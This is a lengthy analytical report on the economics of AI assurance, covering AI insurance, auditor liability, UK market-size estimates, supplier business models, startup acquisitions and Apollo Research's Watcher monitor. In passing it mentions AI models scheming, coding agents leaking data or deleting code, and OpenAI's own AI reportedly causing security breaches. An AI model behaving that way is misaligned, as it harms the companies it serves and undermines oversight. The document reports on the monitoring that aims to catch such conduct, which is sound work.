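| Seller | What it offers | How it judges or controls the risk |
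|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A warranty that pays if a model falls below agreed standards | Measured performance |
| AIUC | Insurance for systems it has certified | The AIUC-1 certificate |
| Armilla | Separate AI liability policies | Technical evaluations |
| Testudo | AI liability policies | Data on AI lawsuits |
| Harbor | Monitoring of AI agents, plus cover for the remaining risk | Its own software |
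| Cowbell | Cyber policies and a separate AI agent policy | AI factors in its cyber risk rating |
| Vouch, Hartford and Hiscox | Ordinary technology policies with an AI clause | Revenue, headcount, industry and past claims |

AIUC and Armilla come closest to making cover depend on an assessment. AIUC certifies a system and then insures it. Its first public customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Armilla told the techUK panel that it had declined to cover firms with immature controls in uses it couldn't confidently assess. It sent some of them to partners for advice, which gave other suppliers at least a little business.

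There is much less evidence that an assessment lowers insurance premiums. techUK's *Understanding AI Insurance and the role it plays in AI Assurance* (2025) describes lower premiums for well-governed firms as if they already existed, but gives no example. Eight months later, in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (2026), written for Armilla, Wahl calls such discounts the right long-term model and says the company is building towards them. Wahl's account is more believable, because a company that already gave discounts for independent audits would probably advertise them.

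These insurers also do much of the assessment themselves. Armilla says it will accept a technical evaluation from the applicant, which leaves room for outside firms, but it began as an evaluation company and has its own tools. As Insurance Thought Leadership points out, an evaluation is not independent when the insurer does it. Insurers, like frontier developers, may therefore prefer to do the work in-house rather than buy it from independent assessors.

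Total premiums for dedicated AI liability cover are still small, and Insurance Thought Leadership calls them "immaterial". Even if they reached $100 million a year and insurers spent 5% of that on outside assessments, all assessors would share $5 million, less than the fixed cost of the one hypothetical supplier in earlier sections.

Large insurers may eventually ask for certification. Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, expects a mix of exclusions and separate AI policies, and can imagine certification standards that help insurers decide whom to cover (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). That is encouraging for firms that sell certificates, but he did not commit Chubb to asking for any.

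### Insurers and assessors are waiting for each other

Assurance firms hope insurers will send them customers. But insurers first need better assurance themselves, so Partnership on AI concludes that insurance is "not a ready-made lever to promote assurance uptake".

An evaluator can measure how often a system fails, but an insurer needs to know what the failures will cost. Suppose a bank's chatbot handles a million conversations a year and gives a wrong answer in 3% of them. If one wrong answer in 10,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $20,000, the insurer should expect

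1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.0001 × $20,000 = $60,000 a year.

If one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a claim, the figure is $600,000. The evaluator's test gives only the 3%. The rest has to come from claims experience, which is scarce. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Exclusions could prolong the shortage, because insurers learn less about losses they don't pay for.

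Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, made a similar complaint in June. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) reports the broker's view that current evaluations were not designed for insurers and favour measured performance over behaviour in real conditions. An evaluator that wants insurers as customers would have to follow systems after testing them and learn which scores predict claims. This could take years, and a small firm would have to pay its staff in the meantime.

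Trout, who did this research before joining AIUC, thinks people overstate the problem of missing data. Every new risk lacks a history, and attacking a live AI system in a test is much cheaper than stressing a nuclear reactor. Insurers also know roughly what a lawsuit costs. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers with very little data estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, which was the right order of magnitude. The latest government report had estimated one in 20,000. So insurers can sometimes start pricing with tests and judgement, and collect claims data as they go. Trout worries more that AI changes so fast that past losses may be a poor guide to future ones.

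A lack of trust between firms and insurers might also favour independent assessors. Firms don't like showing internal data to an insurer that could use it to dispute a claim. Insurers may not want to look either, because one that finds a weakness and does nothing could face a claim itself. Insurance Thought Leadership therefore proposes an independent body between the two, like a credit-rating agency between borrower and lender. The history of credit ratings suggests it is risky to let the insured firm choose and pay that body. An insurer would be a better payer in one respect, since it loses money if the assessor misses something.

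### Did cyber insurance raise security standards?

About twenty years ago, insurers realised that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. If AI insurance follows the same path, the amount of independent checking that cyber insurers paid for or required could indicate how much demand assurance firms can expect.

For years insurers mostly relied on questionnaires. An applicant would tick a box to say that its staff needed a second proof of identity as well as a password to log in. Insurance Thought Leadership estimates that roughly half of those who ticked it had not set this up properly. Competition also discouraged scrutiny. Lukasz Szpruch of the University of Edinburgh told the techUK panel that organisations often chose the insurer that asked for the least scrutiny. An insurer that required a $40,000 audit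 would have lost customers to one that accepted a form.

Incidents did not always lead to better security. Trout describes cases in which insurers' lawyers, to avoid creating evidence of negligence, stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder. This lowered the risk of losing a lawsuit but left the policyholder less able to prevent the next attack.

Cyber insurers became stricter after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021, in which criminals locked victims' data and demanded payment. Many now scan policyholders' systems continuously and require certain controls, including a second login step. Cyber insurance therefore seems to have raised some standards, but late, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the attacks.

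This history is only moderately encouraging for independent assessors. The most advanced cyber insurers built their own technical teams and, in Szpruch's view, have essentially become security companies. Trout adds that cyber insurance is profitable overall, partly because crude measures such as a company's size and industry predict losses fairly well across a large group of customers. An insurer that can make money this way may never need a detailed audit of each customer.

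Outside assessors may have a better chance of winning work from insurers in AI than in cybersecurity. Insurers can scan a company's network from outside, but they learn little from talking to its public chatbot about which payments an internal agent can approve, or what happens when that agent makes a mistake. Someone has to examine the system from inside, and the insurer may not have people who can do it.

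### Why insurers prefer ordinary losses

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent of one another, because the insurer can then plan for the total cost. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It can expect 100 claims, costing $100 million. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 10 claims, so in most years the cost will be between $90 million and $110 million.

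Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model, and there is a 1% chance a year of a fault that causes a $1 million claim at every one of them. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It can't honestly promise to pay unless it has $10 billion available.

Real deployers fall between these cases. They configure their systems differently, but many build on the same few models, and an insurer may not know which of its customers do. An outage at a large technology provider in November 2025 cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. So even insurers that cover only deployers have some reason to want the underlying models assessed. Gallagher Re complains that insurers can't assess restricted models such as Anthropic's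 Mythos, which only a vetted group could use (Risk & Insurance, 2026, *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*).

A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could cost far more than its developer could pay. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. If an AI system helped to cause something similar, a developer with $1 trillion of assets could pay about 6% of the damage. Liability gives the developer no extra reason to prevent the other 94%, because $1 trillion of damage would already bankrupt it.

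Trout wrote in January that OpenAI and Anthropic were already unable to buy enough insurance, because insurers balked at covering multibillion-dollar lawsuits over much smaller harms. The largest technology companies can insure themselves through subsidiaries, as Google and Microsoft do, but a subsidiary is hardly an independent check on its parent.

Trout nevertheless sees catastrophes as the best opportunity for insurers to improve safety. Pooling these risks doesn't work well, so an insurer that covers them can protect itself only by modelling them, inspecting its customers and requiring safeguards, as nuclear insurers do. For AI, Trout suggests a mutual, meaning a nonprofit insurer that its customers own, or, if the industry won't form one, a compulsory pool. Either might hire many evaluators, but neither exists, and developers can go without the cover unless the law requires it.

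Brundage and colleagues likewise expect insurance to be most useful for the risks of using AI, and less so for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. But they think it could give developers an indirect reason to buy audits, because deployers would have a financial reason to prefer audited models if they had to bear clearly defined AI losses. The effect may be weak. For example, a 5% discount on a $100,000 premium would save a bank $5,000, which is unlikely to persuade it to give up a more capable model. Insurance is therefore more likely to bring assessors work from deployers, such as testing a lender's software, than to fund research into whether an unreleased model would sabotage its developer.

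### When somebody sues the assessor

An assessor can also be sued for much more than its fee. If a firm charges a hospital $40,000 for an audit and misses a fault that leads to a $10 million claim, the claim is 250 times the fee. A firm that did 200 such audits a year would have revenue of $8 million, so losing one case could bankrupt it. If each audit carried a one in 400 chance of such a claim, the expected cost per audit would be $25,000, well over half the fee.

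Auditors also risk being sued for honest criticism. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that sues its auditor because an audit done in good faith led to a backlash against its products or a fall in its share price. They warn that auditors may sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need auditing.

An assessor can ask its client to cap any claim at the size of the fee. But the cap might not bind an injured patient or an investor who relied on the report, and readers may trust an assessor less if it has little to lose by being wrong. Brundage and colleagues suggest a legal "safe harbor" that protects auditors only if they follow established good practice. They want lawmakers to draft it carefully so that at least one of the developer and the auditor remains liable to victims.

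California's Senate Bill 813 proposed exempting AI developers from some lawsuits if independent panels had approved their models. That would give developers a strong reason to seek approval and to look for a lenient panel. According to Wahl, Partnership on AI doubts that such an exemption would share the risk fairly between developers and the public, because AI evaluation is still immature.

Large accounting and consulting firms can survive a claim that would put a specialist with a dozen staff out of business, so liability gives them an advantage unrelated to skill. Small firms would normally rely on professional liability insurance, but AI exclusions are reaching those policies too. The insurer WR Berkley has drafted an exclusion for professional liability policies that removes cover for any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, insuranceintel reports. An AI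 assessor with that clause in its policy could be uninsured for the work it sells.

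## How large the market is and how far the estimates can be trusted

The most detailed official estimate of the market covers the UK. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance goods and services there. It estimated that they employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added.

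The consultancy Frontier Economics did the calculation, apparently under a £159,725 contract that Contracts Finder (2023), a government register, lists as running from November 2023 to March 2024. The data therefore predate the EU's Code of Practice, the AIUC-1 certificate and the embedded evaluators. Newer estimates with a published method are hard to find. The paper *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (July 2026) still relies on the British figures, as does *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, by the trade association techUK.

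### Gross value added is smaller than revenue

Gross value added (GVA) is what a firm earns from sales minus what it pays other businesses for goods and services it uses up. Suppose an evaluator charges £1 million for an assessment and spends £300,000 on cloud computing and £200,000 on an outside biology laboratory. Its revenue is £1 million and its GVA is £500,000, which has to cover wages and any profit. Economists use GVA to measure a sector's size because adding up revenues would count the laboratory's £200,000 twice.

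Customers must therefore have spent more than £1.01 billion. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), an article from the English accountants' institute, mistakenly describes that sum as "revenues".

DSIT's main report gives no revenue figure for assurance, but ratios from the wider AI industry allow a rough guess. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, British AI companies had revenue of £14.2 billion and GVA of £5.8 billion in 2023, or 41p of GVA per pound of revenue. At that ratio, assurance revenue would be about £2.5 billion. The government's earlier *Artificial intelligence sector study* found a ratio of 60p at large AI companies and much less at smaller ones. At 60p, assurance revenue would be £1.7 billion. Assurance work is mostly people's time, which raises the ratio, so £1.7 billion may be closer.

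The same sector data cast some doubt on the job count. British AI companies employed 64,539 people in 2023, so 12,572 assurance workers would equal almost a fifth of that workforce. This isn't a true share, because some assurance firms may fall outside the sector study. Still, a count that high seems unlikely unless it defines assurance very broadly.

### Who the 524 firms are

DSIT's definition is broad. It covers advice, training and help with procedures as well as technical tools for assessing AI systems, and it includes firms that build or use AI themselves.

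| Type of firm | Number | GVA |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 | £0.36 billion |
| AI developers | 225 | about £0.61 billion |
| Diversified firms | 182 | about £0.04 billion, together with in-house adopters |
| In-house adopters | 33 | see above |

DSIT published only the specialists' GVA and the total. The other amounts in the table are rough estimates, based on its statement that specialists and developers have 96% of the workforce and on the assumption that workers at the remaining firms produce the average GVA, about £80,000 each.

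Measuring assurance inside a larger business requires separating it from everything else the business does. If an AI developer has 200 employees and five of them test models, only those five should be counted. DSIT's main report does not explain how the consultants, Frontier Economics, made this split. But the 182 diversified firms and 33 in-house adopters have only about 500 assurance workers between them, or just over two each. If these firms include any large consultancies, Frontier Economics must have counted only a small part of the firms' total staff.

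The figures for developers are harder to explain. If their workers also produce £80,000 of GVA each, the 225 developers have about 7,600 assurance workers, or an average of 34 each. But the average company in the 2023 sector data had only 17 people in total working on AI. The developers on DSIT's list may be unusually large, or the count may include people who spend most of their time on something else. Developers provide about 60% of the GVA, so if only half of the work attributed to them was assurance, the total would fall from £1.01 billion to about £0.7 billion.

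Counting developers in the market includes work they do on their own products, which independent suppliers can win only by persuading them to outsource it. But excluding all developers would wrongly omit those that sell testing tools to other companies, since they are third parties to those customers. The UK government wrote in its 2025 roadmap that third-party firms are a "relatively small portion" of the market, but gave no number.

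Even the specialists' £0.36 billion includes advice and training, which are not independent evidence. If those made up half of it (a hypothetical share), £0.18 billion would be left, less than a fifth of the headline figure.

The roadmap also mentions "161 UK-based assurance firms", attributing the estimate to DSIT's 2024 analysis, but repeats the figure of 524 elsewhere. No combination of the four categories in the table adds up to 161. Probably only the 524 figure includes foreign companies that sell in Britain, but the government doesn't say so. If that is right, the 84 specialists, which DSIT describes as UK-based, make up just over half of the UK-based firms.

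### How a change of scope changes the total

Standard industry codes are little help in counting assurance firms, so anyone counting them has to decide which ones qualify. The UK government's *Digital and technologies economic statistics technical report* (2026) warns that these codes often represent fast-changing technology poorly, and classifies companies individually instead. Frontier Economics' *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?* describes an earlier study of data assurance, for which the consultants searched more than 2 million British businesses' descriptions of their own services. An independent report published by the UK government says that study found 890 firms with 30,000 staff.

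A method like this can count a consultancy as a new assurance supplier when it has only rewritten its website. DSIT cites a 2023 government study that found only 17 specialised AI assurance companies, compared with 84 in its own report, as a sign of strong growth. Some of the increase is probably real, but two studies can also show a fivefold increase with no new firms if they search differently or define "specialised" differently.

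Security software is another large item that an estimate can include or leave out. In November 2024, the month it published its assurance estimate, DSIT commissioned a separate study of companies that secure AI and other software. DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) calls its method "experimental". A company that sells filters against prompt injection could plausibly appear in both studies, so adding their totals could count it twice.

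The government's comparison with cybersecurity shows how easily the scope of an estimate can change. The independent report valued Britain's whole cybersecurity industry at nearly £4 billion in 2019, with 43,000 workers. In the foreword to DSIT's 2024 report, a minister gave nearly £4 billion as the value of the country's "assurance ecosystem for cyber security", which should be much smaller. If an AI estimate included security products worth even a tenth of that amount, they would more than double the specialists' total.

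### Why the forecast for 2035 nearly tripled

In 2024 DSIT said the British market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035. Less than a year later, the government said in its roadmap that it could pass £18.8 billion. Both figures measure gross value added and start from the same £1.01 billion, so the second is higher because the government assumed faster growth.

If *g* is the yearly growth rate and growth starts from 2024, then

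GVA in 2035 = £1.01 billion × (1 + *g*)^11.

The market would have to grow by about 18.5% a year for 11 years to reach £6.53 billion, and by about 30.5% a year to reach £18.8 billion. That difference of 12 percentage points in annual growth produces a gap of more than £12 billion.

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* explains that the lower number assumes the market will keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the present barriers remain. This assumption is less cautious than it sounds. Young markets often grow quickly because they start from almost nothing, and few keep up the pace for another decade.

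The higher number assumes that Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption, but the roadmap has no growth model to show how adoption leads to assurance sales. Ministers also described the number inconsistently. The roadmap gave it as "over £18.8 billion", which makes it a minimum. A ministerial statement from the same day, reproduced by the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2025), said "as much as £18.8 billion", which makes it a maximum and fits the assumption better.

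The British AI sector's GVA rose from £5.8 billion in 2023 to £11.8 billion in 2024, and assurance might grow with it. But the number of companies counted also rose by 58%, so some of the growth may again come from finding more firms. The EU has also delayed its high-risk rules since the roadmap came out, which could hold back demand for assurance.

DSIT also estimates that customers might want to buy between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion a year more than suppliers currently sell. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom. The estimate covers purchases that customers could make if they understood the risks and trusted the suppliers, so firms can't count it as current revenue.

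### The $276 billion forecast

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* cites the boldest forecast, in which the global market grows from $1.63 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. That forecast comes from the 2024 AI Assurance Technology market report and requires the market to more than double every year for seven years. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies now spend $177 billion on using AI. On the forecast path, the assurance market would reach about $14.7 billion in 2026, or roughly 8% of today's spending on AI, and would exceed all of today's spending by 2030.

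The forecast's scope is very broad. *Assuring growth* (2024), a Social Market Foundation briefing that drew on it, covers technologies for alignment, security, auditing, authentication and risk management, most of which still needed research before anyone could use them at scale. Such a market would include a developer's spending on aligning its own model, even if it never hired an outside firm. *Assuring growth* also called for the British government to put £60 million into these technologies, so a large forecast suited its argument.

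A Social Market Foundation briefing calculated that British firms could gain more than £18 billion a year by 2030. This figure is unrelated to the government's £18.8 billion for 2035, but the two are easy to confuse and can seem to confirm each other.

The British and global estimates count different things, because even the lower guess at British revenue, £1.7 billion (about $2.1 billion), exceeds the estimated world market in 2023. DSIT says the British market is larger than those of the United States, Germany and France only relative to the size of each economy, so it isn't claiming that Britain has most of the world's AI assurance.

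### The few hundred people who assess frontier models

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that "only a few hundred" people worldwide work full time for the specialised nonprofits and government institutes that assess frontier AI. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. Together the three employ around 140 to 170 people, most of them civil servants.

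If the worldwide total was 300, Britain's assurance industry was about 42 times as large by headcount. The two groups barely overlap, because DSIT left out nonprofits and academic institutes, which don't sell commercial services, and a government institute isn't a firm. The British market estimate therefore wouldn't change if METR tripled in size, and the 524 firms' sales could double with no increase in the number of people able to test an unreleased model for sabotage.

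Spending is just as lopsided. If nine developers each bought $5 million of outside auditing a year, as in the earlier example, they would spend about £35 million in total, or roughly 2% of even the lower guess at British assurance revenue.

Brundage and colleagues based their estimate on public information and called the staff numbers approximate. The numbers could also go out of date quickly. If Anthropic and Accenture spend an average of $400 million a year on building evaluation capacity, and each person costs $400,000 to employ and equip, that would pay for 1,000 people. A single contract could then expand the frontier workforce more than years of growth at the specialist firms.

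### Planning a business around these figures

Founders often tell investors that they need only 1% of a large market. In AI assurance, that 1% could mean almost anything:

| 1% of | GVA a year | Staff, at £80,000 of GVA each |
|---|---|---|
| The government's 2035 forecast of £18.8 billion | £188 million | 2,350 |
| Frontier Economics' 2035 forecast of £6.53 billion | £65 million | 816 |
| All British suppliers, 2024 | £10.1 million | 126 |
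| British specialists only, 2024 | £3.6 million | 45 |

The last row is the most relevant to a firm that sells independent testing, but it still overstates the market for testing because it includes advice and training.

DSIT's findings about customers are more useful than its totals. Specialised firms broadly agreed that their business comes mainly from financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where checks are already routine. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 94% were familiar with compliance audits and 35% with red-teaming. A frontier evaluator whose main skill is red-teaming may therefore have to explain its product to most buyers before discussing a price. In finance, it might do better to call the work risk management, the term people there prefer.

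A supplier would learn more about whether it can make a living by ringing fifty banks and asking how much they paid outsiders to test their AI systems last year than by reading published market estimates. Suppose four had each spent £25,000 and the rest nothing. If the country has 350 similar banks, that suggests about 28 customers spending £700,000 a year in total, enough to support a handful of specialists. The sample is small, and the true figure could easily be double or half that. But the survey would measure what banks actually buy and give the supplier four potential customers to contact again.

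## What kinds of supplier are emerging and which can pay their way

Whether a supplier can cover its costs depends on what it sells, how often customers buy again and who funds its losses until it breaks even. Four kinds of organisation now offer independent AI assurance, although some fit more than one category.

| Kind of supplier | Examples | Main cost | Income that recurs | Chief threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
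| Specialist evaluators | Apollo Research, Goodfire | Scarce researchers | Tests of each new model | A developer leaves or withdraws access |
| Accountancy and consulting firms | Accenture, KPMG, Schellman | Trained staff, quality review, legal claims | Yearly reports for existing clients | Other business with the company they assess |
| Security and software vendors | Enkrypt AI, Promptfoo before its sale | Engineers and sales staff | Subscriptions | A larger platform adds the same feature |
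| Nonprofits | METR, Transluce | Researchers | Grants, if donors renew them | Donors lose interest or a developer withdraws access |

A specialist evaluator has to keep paying its researchers between contracts. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI will take two person-years of work, or about $800,000 at the $400,000 per person used earlier. A firm of 20 people, roughly Apollo's size in January, would need ten such contracts every year to cover its costs, but the broad list of frontier developers used earlier has only nine names. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* adds that an evaluator can spread its research over several developers only if outside assessment of training runs becomes normal practice rather than a special arrangement with one cooperative company.

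Accountancy and consulting firms can wait for the market to grow because they have income from other work. Accenture could easily fund a loss-making evaluation team for a decade. But its size can also create conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that an organisation embedded in a frontier developer should have no other significant commercial business with that developer. Accenture's Claude practice would make this condition very hard to meet at Anthropic.

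Software vendors pay once to build a product and can then sell it many times. At Enkrypt AI's top listed price of $1,499 a month, a vendor with fixed costs of $6 million a year would need about 334 customers to cover them, and more to cover sales staff and support. The vendor doesn't have to negotiate access with OpenAI to sell such a product, but a larger company can copy it.

Nonprofits such as METR, which has $71 million in recent commitments, can do work that no customer will pay for, but they depend on donors renewing their grants. *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* asks funders to support independent assurance capacity, especially at nonprofits, which suggests that its publisher, Partnership on AI, doesn't expect customers to pay for all of it.

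Every supplier that handles a developer's secrets also has to pay for security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators also buy assurance as well as supply it. Apollo said in November 2025 that it was working towards ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 certificates and a SOC 2 report.

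### What venture funding shows

Venture investors fund a company because it might be worth far more later. A large funding round therefore reflects what investors expect, and a company can raise one with hardly any customers.

The interpretability company Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, in a round that Menlo Ventures led and Anthropic joined (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

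If investors value a mature company of this kind at ten times its yearly revenue, Goodfire would need revenue of $125 million a year to justify its February valuation. That is almost three times the $45 million that nine developers would spend on all outside auditing in the earlier example, so its investors are presumably counting on customers outside frontier assurance. Work-Bench, one of the investors, says the money will also pay for the core product and for partnerships in AI agents and the life sciences.

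OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire is harder to interpret. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times during the summer, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's own AI had caused security breaches. The reported price was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. This suggests that a developer in a crisis may put a very high value on tools that explain its models. But one company's interest in buying Goodfire doesn't show that Goodfire could attract many customers who pay every year.

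### When security companies buy AI security startups

Security vendors can reward their investors in a more established way, by selling to a larger security company. In August 2024, Cisco announced that it intended to buy Robust Intelligence, whose software tests AI models for weaknesses and filters their traffic. Palo Alto Networks announced its purchase of Protect AI in April 2025, and F5 and Check Point announced acquisitions within a week of each other that September.

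| Buyer | Startup | Announced | Where the buyer planned to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | Security Cloud, its security platform |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | Prisma AIRS, its AI security platform |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | Its platform for delivering and protecting applications |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | Infinity, its security platform |
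| OpenAI | Promptfoo | March 2026 | Frontier, its platform for AI agents |

F5 put the price of its CalypsoAI acquisition at $180 million. Large companies pay prices like that because they want the technology, the staff or a head start on their rivals, so we can't tell from the price whether the startup was making money.

A startup with a good product may still be unable to survive alone, because winning customers is expensive. In a hypothetical example, a customer pays $25,000 a year for an AI filter and keeps it for two years. Serving that customer costs $10,000 a year, which leaves $30,000 over the two years. If the startup has to spend $30,000 on sales staff, trials and paperwork to win the customer, it makes nothing. A company that already sells the same customer a firewall might spend only $3,000 to add the filter to the contract, and would make $27,000.

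On this reading, the acquisitions are good for customers who want AI security and for founders who want to sell. They are less encouraging for anyone hoping to build a lasting independent firm, because the acquirer gains most in the areas where the startup was weakest.

Bundling then makes it harder for the remaining startups to win customers. If an independent filter costs a bank $100,000 a year and its existing security supplier offers a similar one for $20,000 extra, the independent product has to be worth at least $80,000 more to the bank. The bank must also put any new vendor through a security review, which it can skip with its existing supplier. Most customers will probably take the bundle, though a better filter may still win at a bank where one failure could cost millions.

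Evaluators that don't sell filters could benefit from these acquisitions. A security company that reports its filter blocks 95% of attacks is assessing its own product, so a bank choosing between Cisco and Palo Alto Networks might want results from a tester that works for neither. Each acquisition also removes a startup that could have offered that comparison. Still, a bank that chose a bundled filter to save money may not want to pay for a comparison.

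### Selling software to pay for research

Apollo Research is trying to combine two of these businesses. It tests frontier models for scheming, or pursuing their own goals while appearing to follow instructions. It now also sells software to companies that use AI agents. If the software sells well, it could pay for research that developers won't buy and make Apollo less dependent on any one developer.

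In January 2026 Apollo Research left its nonprofit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It said demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to serve at scale as a nonprofit. It raised an undisclosed amount in a first investment round led by the venture firm 50Y, and bought its intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer. Philanthropy still funds some of its research and governance work, so Apollo does not yet expect customers to cover all its costs.

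A month later Apollo introduced Watcher in partnership with the networking company Tailscale. Watcher monitors coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, and can stop one that is about to leak data or delete a company's code. It has a free version and a paid one for large organisations. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that Watcher catches 93% of serious failures, raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless actions, and adds 3–5% to the cost of running an agent.

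Apollo Research now says Watcher monitors trillions of tokens a month at fast-growing startups and multinational companies, but its revenue from this could still be modest. If customers ran three trillion tokens a month at $0.70 per million, the average price Menlo Ventures gives for closed models, they would spend $2.1 million a month on their agents. If Apollo charged 5% of that, it would earn $105,000 a month, or about $1.3 million a year, enough to employ three people at $400,000 each.

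This estimate is very rough. Coding agents may use more expensive models, some customers may use only the free version, and the 5% is based on what Watcher adds to running costs, because Apollo publishes no price for large customers. But the estimate shows why a huge number of tokens does not guarantee a large income. Apollo would need several times the estimated income to pay for its present staff.

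Watcher may be most valuable to Apollo as a source of evidence about how agents fail in ordinary companies. Apollo can collect this evidence without a frontier developer's approval, while an evaluator that works only with developers sees only what they allow. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a monitoring team in which researchers build monitors, product staff deploy them with customers, and both learn from the results. Apollo also plans to publish its findings so that developers can improve their own monitoring.

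### Has Apollo drifted from safety work?

The usual worry about this strategy is that the paying business gradually takes over. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, an essay from the research organisation Apart, argues for profit-making AI safety companies but warns founders of this risk, noting that "investors invest for profit". It advises them to take investment late, so that they keep control, and to grow fast only once they have real demand, such as $1 million in annual recurring revenue.

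Apollo took investment before it introduced Watcher, so it did not follow the first piece of advice very closely. It did reserve one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. Apollo plans to add a second mission director when the board grows to six. A mission director can object, but the other directors can outvote them if all directors have equal votes.

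In May, Apollo said that evaluations had become the second priority of its research on scheming, behind more basic research on how scheming might arise in future models. Apollo argued that tests of today's models can't reveal what the next generation will do. The basic research is even harder to sell than an evaluation, so the change is less of a drift than it first appears.

By September, Apollo was moving back towards assessment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says Apollo had spent the previous couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator. It argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. The OpenAI pilot followed in November. So far there is little sign that Watcher has displaced the safety work, but less than a year has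 passed. The pressure should be greatest later, when the investors want a return and a product engineer can bring in more money than a researcher.

### The conflict between selling tools and judging their buyers

Apollo Research's published conflict-of-interest policy is stricter than many. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks companies to pay a fair market price for its work, never lets payment depend on the result, and takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Apollo also keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

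Apollo published these norms before it introduced Watcher, and they do not mention selling products to a developer under assessment. Suppose OpenAI paid Apollo $800,000 for an evaluation and $3 million a year for monitoring software. A harsh report would then put $3.8 million of income at risk instead of $800,000, and the people who depended on the software sales would know that. The arrangement would also break the AI Evaluator Forum's condition about other significant business.

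Apollo could avoid this fairly cheaply by refusing to sell Watcher to the developers it assesses. It would lose few potential customers, because thousands of companies use coding agents and only a few build frontier models, but the ones it lost would include some of the largest users of coding agents.

Apollo would still have a less obvious conflict, because it looks for weaknesses in products that compete with its own. It has tested Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether a Claude Code agent may take its next action, and OpenAI's auto-review for its coding agent, Codex. Apollo's Watcher does much the same job and works with both agents. Apollo could therefore sell more of Watcher after a damaging finding and lose customers after a good score. It also learns how its rivals' products fail before the public does.

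Apollo's experience of building monitors probably makes it a better judge of other people's, so banning this kind of work would be a poor solution. Instead, Apollo could have a second organisation check the most important results, and mention Watcher in every report on a rival system. Since the September pilot with OpenAI, Apollo has been moving from testing individual monitors to embedded evaluations, which look at monitors more broadly, but the conflict remains in a different form.

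Anthropic and OpenAI have an advantage here too, because they can improve the monitors that come with their agents and they control how outside software connects to those agents. A company that gets adequate monitoring with Claude Code may not pay extra for Watcher. Apollo set out to depend less on frontier developers, but in this market two of them are both its suppliers and its competitors.

Goodfire has a different conflict of interest, since Anthropic has invested in it and it now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. OpenAI may worry about leaks, while outsiders may wonder whether Goodfire would judge OpenAI fairly. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The Forum's letter says that frontier developers should not own or govern embedded evaluators, but it isn't obvious whether a minority stake counts as ownership.

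Anthropic's shareholding in Goodfire is less of a concern while Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who can judge its tools by using them. The shareholding would matter much more if Goodfire began to issue public verdicts on whether models were safe, and Goodfire would certainly be a poor choice to judge Anthropic.

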